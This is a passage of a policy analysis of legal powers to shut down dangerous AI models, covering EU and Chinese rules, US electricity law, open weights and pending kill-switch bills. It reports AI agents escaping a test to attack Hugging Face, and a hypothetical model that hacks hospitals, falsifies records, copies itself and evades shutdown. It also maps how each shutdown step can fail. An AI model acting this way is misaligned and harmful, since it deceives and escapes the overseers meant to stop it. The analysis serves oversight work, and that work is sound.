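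The escapes are also a difficult first case. Article 93 covers restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model from the market, and some of the models were still in testing. The Commission holds that a provider's duties run from the start of the model's main training until its retirement. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori, who sees no consensus on how the powers apply before release, because the act is a product law built around placing products on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could say it had shut the model down and moved to another.

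These doubts would not arise in Example A, because the model is already on sale and cyberattack is one of the risks listed in the act. The Commission could first request better filters, then restrict the model if they failed. Even a full withdrawal would apply only in the EU, so attackers elsewhere could still use the model against European computers.

### China's emergency-response system

China is preparing for AI emergencies through the system it uses for earthquakes and epidemics. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security among the dangers that need mass monitoring and prevention. In September 2025 the national committee for cybersecurity standards issued guidelines on generative AI that follow the four phases of Chinese emergency law: preparation, early warning,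 response and recovery. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. The guidelines are advisory and create no new power to shut a model down. But since 2023 providers of generative AI able to influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment, so officials could presumably withdraw permission. Chinese regulators have also acted quickly through institutions they control. After OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread through companies and local governments in early 2026, they restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security.

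## Copies, open weights and backup power: where a lawful order would still fail

A valid order binds the company that receives it, but others may be running the same model. Anthropic, for instance, cannot switch off the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's classified systems. Whether an order works depends on who holds the weights, who runs the computers and, if neither will act, who supplies the electricity.

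### Who can switch off a hosted model

The developer can make the most precise changes. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists five: blocking particular users, limiting how often people use the model, removing a capability, prohibiting a use, and shutting the model down. In one example, the developer restricts everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services and energy companies. An agency drafting an urgent order could ask for a list of approved customers, because a complete shutdown would also cut off hospitals that rely on the model.

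A cloud company that sells access to the developer's model as one of its own services can close that service without the developer's help. Cloud companies also rent computers to customers who install models themselves. They usually don't know which models those customers run, but once someone identifies an account, they can suspend it and stop its machines.

Some businesses license the weights and run the model on their own computers. The developer can cancel the licence, but the model keeps running until the business stops it. A federal injunction binds the defendant, its agents and people who knowingly act in concert with them, so an injunction against the developer probably wouldn't bind an independent customer. In the 3FN case, the judge's order expressly covered the data centres and carriers that served the company. An order against a widely licensed model would likewise have to cover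 the customers running it, and officials would need the developer's customer list to write it.

### The Brown University scenario

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examine whether, if nobody with direct control of a dangerous system stopped it, American officials could cut its electricity. They conclude that "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law".

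The paper is about a middle range of danger, where a power cut would be most useful. This range covers moderately capable systems running on hardware that officials can identify, when no developer can shut down the software. In a civilizational emergency, officials might disregard the legal obstacles. A system that can move to new computers faster than anyone can find it would survive the loss of one building.

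In the paper's example, a mid-sized firm licenses a developer's model, adapts it for commercial cyber work and runs it in a colocation data centre, a building where many companies keep their computers. Over several weeks the system gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities. It also falsifies the firm's records, so the firm sees nothing wrong. The developer has no operational control over the adapted copy.

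The white paper sets out six responses, in order of escalation:

| Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or the business using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it from networks and cancel its access credentials | Developer or cloud company | It holds credentials nobody knows about |
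| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Compel others to disconnect the site from the internet | Network companies and the data-centre operator | Many companies must act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
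| 6. Disconnect the site from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or the system uses computers abroad |

Communications law limits the fifth response, as already described, because it lets the President close wire facilities only in war or under a threat of war. The sixth is the least precise and most disruptive, because it cuts off every other tenant in the building.

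The data-centre operator is in a much better position than the utility to cut power, because it controls the circuits between the backup generators and the customers' machines. It can usually shut off one customer's equipment and leave the rest of the building running. If the operator refuses, officials would do better to ask a judge to order it to act than to ask the utility to disconnect the site. Colgan and colleagues also think that going through the courts is the realistic route.

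A court might not act quickly enough. The FTC got its 3FN order quickly because it had gathered its evidence before suing. In the Brown example, officials would first have to work out which machines were responsible while the firm's records misled them. According to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), the system might copy itself elsewhere before officials got a court order and carried it out.

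The white paper identifies five ways a power shutdown could fail, including difficulty locating the system, backup power at the site, and legal and institutional uncertainty. Locating the system is hard partly because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so many smaller and less visible sites could host a copy. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how long identification can take even when everyone cooperates. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

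### Who may cut off the electricity?

The best-known emergency power over electricity is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act of 1935. It lets the Secretary of Energy order temporary connections and the generation, delivery or transmission of electricity after finding an emergency caused by a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or facilities, "or other causes". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) describes this as broad discretion to require almost any temporary change to the electricity system. The Energy Department used the power in 39 events from 2000 to 1 October 2026, 23 of them weather-related.

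The statute's verbs are mostly about supplying electricity, though a government lawyer could argue that power to direct its "delivery" includes power to stop delivering it to one customer. The department's regulation, which the mid-Atlantic grid operator PJM (2024) reproduced in a meeting paper, applies the section to those who own or operate facilities for generating, transmitting or distributing electricity. This doesn't cover a data centre that only buys power, so the order would have to go to its utility.

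The government's argument became weaker in September 2026, when the D.C. Circuit threw out an order that had delayed the closure of a Michigan coal plant. The court held that the section covers "a grid-reliability risk that calls for an immediate response" from the department. A data centre running a dangerous model may draw electricity normally and pose no such risk. If the model were attacking power companies, as in the Brown example, the department would have a better case.

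Section 215A of the same act, added in 2015, lets the President declare a grid security emergency if a cyberattack, or one of a few other listed threats, endangers the grid's reliability. The Secretary may then order emergency measures without notice or a hearing, for 15 days at a time. The orders can bind users of critical electric infrastructure as well as its owners and operators, so they might cover a large data centre. But the measures must protect the grid, and an attack that affected only hospitals wouldn't qualify. The statute also requires a "malicious act", and a data centre's lawyers could question whether a model acting without human direction had committed one.

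Utilities can generally disconnect a customer on their own authority, immediately for dangerous wiring and after notice for unpaid bills. Neither ground covers what the customer's computers are doing, and a utility that cut off power for that reason would risk a lawsuit. It would probably wait for a court order, even if it believed the officials.

### Backup generators and private power plants

On 26 January 2026, during a cold snap, Energy Secretary Chris Wright used section 202(c) to authorize PJM to make data centres and factories switch to backup generators, according to Bloomberg's *Top US Grid Gets OK to Divert Data Center Power to Households* (2026). A similar order under the same section during a May heat wave allowed PJM to curtail data centres, according to Zhang's *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts* (2026).

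Neither order would have stopped a model from running. For three days, the May order let PJM call on data centres' own generators as a last resort to avoid imposing blackouts (Gibson Dunn's *DOE's Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers' Backup Power* (2026)). This was meant to free electricity for other customers while the data centres kept working. The Congressional Research Service could not establish how much grid operators had used backup generators in these emergencies.

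The Brown paper points to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Two incidents in Virginia fit that description. Faults on high-voltage lines caused about 70 data centres to disconnect from the grid in July 2024 and about 40, which had been using as much electricity as more than a million homes, in February 2025. Backup generators commonly have enough fuel on site for a day or more, and operators can have more delivered, so a model might still be running two days after a utility disconnected its data centre.

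A sudden disconnection can also endanger the grid. Generators must match demand continuously, and when the Virginia data centres disconnected, grid operators had to cut supply quickly to avoid damage. PJM managed because the lost demand was under 2,000 megawatts. Some single sites now use more than half that, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Large Load Growth* (2026) warns that grid operators have no assured way to see or control what these customers do. Officials could reduce the danger by warning the grid operator first, though this would add a step to an urgent order.

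Some new data centres may have no grid connection to cut. Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt site in West Texas with its own gas-fired power, and Microsoft and Chevron are developing another of about 2 gigawatts nearby, according to *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026). By October 2026 developers had proposed more than 115 gigawatts of off-grid gas plants for data centres, according to industry data in *Clean energy’s role in the AI transformation* (Haq, 2026). Developers won't build all of these plants, but where they do, officials would have to stop the gas supply or get the operator to shut the site down.

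Cutting electricity to a whole region would overcome some of these obstacles, but Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, reserves shutting down power infrastructure for the most severe of three classes of incident, in which governments accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. He also warns that copies could lie dormant on other devices and start again when the power returned.

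### Recalling an open-weight model

In Example C, the developer of the open-weight model cannot recall the copies and usually has no list of who holds them. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues called their restrictions "largely unenforceable" for openly released models, and developers still have no way to switch off a stranger's copy.

Electricity law does not help here either. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down AI systems in data centres as fairly straightforward, but leaves open whether anyone could stop many copies running on consumer hardware.

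An order could still reduce the number of people using the model. Sites that host the model's files could remove them, which would stop casual downloads, although people could repost the files or share them privately. The largest open-weight models need several expensive chips, so many users rent machines to run them. Cloud companies could withdraw ready-made versions and close accounts that investigators identified. They would find it harder to detect a copy that a customer had renamed or retrained. A small model can run on a laptop without any cloud company.

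Commercial users are the easiest to reach because they have premises, customers and regulators. CISA could order civilian federal agencies to remove the model, FDA could stop a medical device that relied on it, and a court could bar a company from using it in ways that injured consumers. These orders would do most good if the danger were a fault in the model itself, such as a hidden weakness or bad medical advice, because its ordinary users would be at risk. If the danger were criminals using the model to attack computers, the orders would mainly remove it from people who obey the law, including those using it for defence.

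Export law is least useful after a model's weights are published, because it excludes published software. A file counts as published once it is posted on an open website, if the owner doesn't restrict its further distribution. Even the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have exempted published weights. Some developers release weights under licences that restrict who may use them or how, and Commerce could argue that these models were never fully published.

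Commerce could also change the exclusion. In 2020 it kept control over files for making gun parts even when someone posts them online, if the files are ready to load into a machine such as a 3D printer. A similar exception for dangerous weights would let the department act against an American who posted or reposted them. But it would face the same free-speech objections as any ban on publishing and do nothing about copies already abroad.

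### If the developer cooperates

Most emergencies will probably never get this far. Anthropic obeyed the June letter the same evening, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 and cut off the maker of the Kumma bear without being ordered to. Large developers want to keep selling in the United States, and their executives don't want their systems breaking into hospitals. If a developer running its model on its own servers will act within hours, nobody needs to ask the utility to cut the power.

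That is probably right for Example A, the hosted model whose safeguards fail, and for a companion chatbot run by an established company. The Brown scenario requires that a private firm hold the weights, that its monitoring fail, and that the data-centre operator refuse to act or be unreachable, all at the same time. Colgan and colleagues answer that these failures are not independent, because a capable system could deceive or pressure the people who would otherwise stop it. This is a strong answer for a system with that ability, but a phone call to the data-centre operator would very likely be enough to stop a less capable one.

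The objection is weaker where being willing to help doesn't give anyone control. Even if willing, OpenAI could not have promptly stopped its agents' attack on Hugging Face, because it didn't know the agents were its own. A developer that has licensed its weights may want to help but have no access to the customer's copy. The same is true of the developer in Example C.

Data on past incidents give the objection limited support. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 reported cases of harm from AI, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he retained. Where someone could have stopped the system, cases of informational, economic and societal harm mostly lacked the legal or institutional means to do so, while cases involving physical harm or AI agents mostly lacked the technical means. The sample may miss problems that companies fixed quietly, and few of the cases resemble the Brown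 scenario. The data still suggest that giving officials a clearer power would help least with AI agents.

Colgan and colleagues criticize current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

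## Bills that would create an emergency power over AI models

One bill before Congress, the House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would partly address that criticism. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI model, and require the company to keep a working way to do so. Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

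Its main rival is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill mostly concerns audits and incident reports, but it would also give the Commerce Department an emergency power. In October, Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. That draft would require Commerce to persuade a judge before acting.

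| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
| What the government must show | A listed kind of incident has already happened | A "present or impending" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A foreseeable, imminent risk on the same scale |
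| When a court can review the grounds | After the order, if the company petitions within 60 days | After a final order, which may come 45 days into the shutdown | Before any order |

All three texts explicitly regulate AI models, so officials would not have to argue that a chatbot is an "article", a medical device or an export. Most of the existing powers fail at that step.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

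Homeland Security would act through CISA, the agency that issues emergency directives to civilian federal agencies. An order could go only to a company that offers a model to others through a hosted or similar service. The model's computing must have cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and the company must have earned at least $500 million from the model in the previous calendar year.

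Read literally, the revenue test would exempt every new model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, went on sale in June 2026, so they had no 2025 revenue. Homeland Security could argue that the "technology" is Claude as a whole, and the bill requires the department to update the definitions by rule within 90 days. That rule could probably fix the problem, but if it didn't, a company's lawyers would raise the exemption in the first emergency.

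The Secretary can act only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- the model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million;
- the model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
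- the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower in that it requires an incident to have already occurred. Amazon's report on Fable 5 would probably not have counted, since it described what researchers had got the model to do in a test. The text is also broader, because three of the four kinds of incident require no injury, and an agent that concealed one trivial action from a monitor could qualify.

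The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which its sponsors cite in support of it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that an incident must happen outside "structured testing" and involve a system that the company offers to others. The attack began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. Homeland Security could argue that the attack was not part of structured testing, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. It would have a much harder time showing that an unreleased model met the second condition. The drafting stamp on the bill's text is 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which probably explains the mismatch.

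An order must be proportionate to the incident. It can stop the model, cut off users or suspend particular accounts, and the Secretary must consider rules that add milder steps such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or returning to an earlier version. The company must also preserve the weights and usage records and warn its users. After a hearing, penalties could reach $20 million a day for ignoring an order and $2 million a day for other violations.

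The company must comply with the order while it appeals. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary then has five days to answer. If the Secretary doesn't answer, the request counts as denied. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. Under pesticide law, a company gets a quicker hearing, and an emergency order can end automatically. The Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for orders and no rule on when the Secretary must lift one.

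The government might also learn of an incident late, because companies would have 15 days to report one after becoming aware of it, which is a long time if an agent is still running. Moran has introduced a separate bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would require reports to Commerce within seven days, according to an opinion article that Lieu's office republished (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026)). The Kill Switch Act also excuses any violation that results from a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days. A company might therefore face no penalty if its shutdown mechanism failed on the day officials needed it.

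In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when every unfinished bill lapses. If it doesn't pass, he can reintroduce it from a stronger position, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November and will set the chamber's agenda in the new year.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a model. Because it covers internal use, it could apply to experimental agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. Emergency orders could apply to any company, regardless of revenue, that has trained or started training a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

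The risk must arise from one of three things the model might do: give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. The bill excludes information that people can get elsewhere, unless the only other source is another general-purpose AI model. The exclusion would therefore not have helped Anthropic in June, when its best argument was that rival models could find the same flaws as Fable 5.

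The word "imminent" limits the government less in this bill than in pesticide or mining law. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Only the risk has to be present or impending, so an official could say that it is present as soon as a model is capable of the damage, even if the damage is far off. A judge might insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but the definition gives the government a good argument for the broader reading.

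Commerce would normally start with a provisional order, after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, Commerce can skip the notice but must explain why in writing. The order lasts 45 days at most. The company has ten days to request a hearing, and Commerce then has 30 days to hold it and reach a decision. At the hearing, Commerce must disclose the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order. It can then issue a final order for 90 days, and can renew it only on a new finding. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and Commerce must lift it once the company meets them.

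Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic offered none of these protections. But the bill also bars courts from reviewing a provisional order unless the company raises a constitutional claim. The June restrictions lasted 18 days, so under this bill they could have ended before any judge considered whether Commerce had the facts right. A user or company that objected on free-speech grounds could still sue immediately.

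Only the federal district court in Washington could hear a challenge to a final order, and it could set aside only an arbitrary or unlawful one. Each day of disobedience could cost $10 million, and anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill would also make its emergency section the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Another export letter like Lutnick's would lead to a dispute over whether the real ground was catastrophic risk or military intelligence. The restriction could also undercut Lieu's Kill Switch Act if Congress passed both bills, because courts could not read another law as authorizing such an emergency order unless that law expressly referred to this section, and Lieu's bill does not.

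Two essays from the AI safety community criticize the design. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that companies would have to report several kinds of incident that hurt nobody, such as a model escaping its developer's control, but that the government could act only on very large dangers. A loose reading of "present" risk would narrow that gap. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the many duties of a new Under Secretary of Commerce, including writing rules, licensing auditors, reviewing incident reports and advising on emergency orders. Those duties matter in an emergency because, under the bill, auditors are supposed to refer an imminent danger to Commerce within 72 hours, and somebody there has to understand the referral.

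The new office could raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to amend the law to cover those models.

According to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, the House sent the bill to its energy and science committees. On 19 November Trahan published a revised summary that would let states keep stricter laws, but the new bill text was not out by the end of the month.

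### Anthropic's draft

Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to petition a federal court to block a model's release or use. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that no other agency or official could suspend a model. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft reflected proposals the company had promoted since June and called them "sensible policies" (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)).

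Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says that the draft would arguably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. That objection seems overstated, since a judge who had already found an imminent risk of 50 deaths would be unlikely to ignore it, but the wording does favor the company.

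Evaluators would also be weaker than under the FRONTIER Act. They could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering cheaper and less demanding audits. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell Commerce, as in the FRONTIER Act, but Commerce would then have to build its own case for the court.

Anthropic has an obvious interest here. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks the company fears enforcement against itself more than a government too weak to enforce rules against everyone. Anthropic's 2026 disputes with Commerce and the Pentagon also give it a fair argument for requiring officials to go to a judge first.

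A judge might not be able to act in time. If an evaluator discovered a danger, Commerce might need days to write a case that could withstand an expert reply from the developer. A bill that let Commerce act alone for a few days, but required it to go to court within that time, would give the company most of the protection of a prior court order.

Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. But the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on overriding state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

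### California's recommendations

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, an earlier proposal that would have required developers of very large models to be able to shut down the copies they controlled. He objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, had warned in Fortune that a kill switch would discourage people from building on other developers' open models, although the final text did not cover copies outside the developer's control.

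Newsom changed course after the summer's incidents. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules and revived the idea of a kill switch (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). He released the resulting recommendations in Washington on 18 November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, require independent testing throughout a model's life, and let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

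The recommendations have no legal force. An immediate shutdown implies that an official would act before a court rules, as the DMV does with robotaxis. Legislators would still have to specify by statute which official can act, what counts as an emergency, and how soon a company gets a hearing. They could copy the hearing deadlines from the DMV's robotaxi rules.

California has unusual leverage because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there. But a state order to switch off a model everywhere would affect customers in the other 49 states, and the company would argue that California cannot regulate the whole country's commerce. An order to stop serving Californians would be easier to defend in court. It would also be easy to carry out, as OpenAI's block in Italy showed, but attackers elsewhere would keep their access.

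Federal law might preempt a state's power to shut down AI models before the state ever used it. Anthropic's draft, as leaked, would preempt it. The FRONTIER Act as introduced probably would not do so expressly, because it bars new state duties only on disclosure, audits and incident reporting, and its exclusivity clause binds only federal officials. A company could still argue that the state power conflicts with the federal scheme.

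### Who should hold the power?

Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026)). In August he told CNBC that advanced models were already hacking other companies without permission (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). Moran emphasizes companies' duty and wants people to keep the ability to control what they build (PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*).

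Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, says the catch is that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. The Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but the President appoints all three. The Act's best protection against abuse is review by the court of appeals, but a company might be offline for weeks before the judges ruled.

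Lieu's supporters could reply that officials have already shut down a model without any of these bills, and that a statute with listed triggers and a right of appeal would be better than another letter under export rules. That reply works for the FRONTIER Act, which would replace the improvised powers with one with deadlines and published reasons. It is much weaker for the Kill Switch Act, which would leave the export power unchanged, so a hostile administration could use whichever power was more convenient.

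*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier, Lawfare, 2026) raises a different objection, warning that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The Kill Switch Act specifies who decides and lists the available measures, but its definition of an incident is weak. The definition covers concealment and unintended goals, which appear to some degree in many AI agents, so the bill could give a Secretary grounds to act against almost any large developer. Requiring some evidence of likely serious harm for each kind of incident would fix much of this, and officials could still act before ten people had died.

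Attackers could also target a shutdown mechanism. In 2004 and 2005, intruders took over the wiretapping function built into Vodafone Greece's telephone network and listened in on about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. Someone who took over an AI provider's shutdown controls could cut off hospitals and businesses that rely on its models, and a forged government order might do the same damage with less effort.

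This risk is smaller than it sounds for hosted models. Their providers can already turn them off, as Anthropic did within hours in June, and the Kill Switch Act would leave the controls with the company. The risk would grow if Homeland Security required a standard mechanism that officials could operate remotely, but the bill does not require one. A related weakness is that the bill requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules but does not repeat that duty in the section on emergency orders.

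### Gaps the bills would close or leave open

These bills best cover a hosted model whose safeguards fail, as in Example A. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce act before an attack if it could show a risk of damage above $1 billion, and would protect people from both American and foreign attackers. The clearest ground for action under the Kill Switch Act would be $100 million in damage that had already happened. The government could also argue that a jailbroken model was pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, but a court might think Congress meant only a model acting on its own. The FTC and the states would still be responsible for dealing with smaller attacks.

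The legal position of the companion chatbot in Example B would not change. Encouraging self-harm is not among the dangers covered by the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft. To use the Kill Switch Act, officials would have to link ten deaths to the chatbot or show that it was pursuing a goal of its own. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both leave state child-safety laws in place.

For the open-weight model in Example C, the bills would help only before the developer posts the weights. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce forbid the release, which would remove the doubt about jurisdiction but not the free-speech objection to a ban on publishing. Its orders would also cover modified versions of a model and later models trained largely on that model's outputs. But they would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. A stranger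 who had already downloaded the weights could keep running them. The Kill Switch Act mostly covers hosted services, although Homeland Security would have to consider weight distribution when it updates the definitions.

Businesses that have licensed a model and run it themselves would often not be covered either. The Kill Switch Act could cover a cloud company that earned enough from selling access to the model, but it would not cover the mid-sized firm in the Brown University scenario. Neither House bill gives officials a new power to order a data centre or a utility to cut off a machine when the company running it does not respond.
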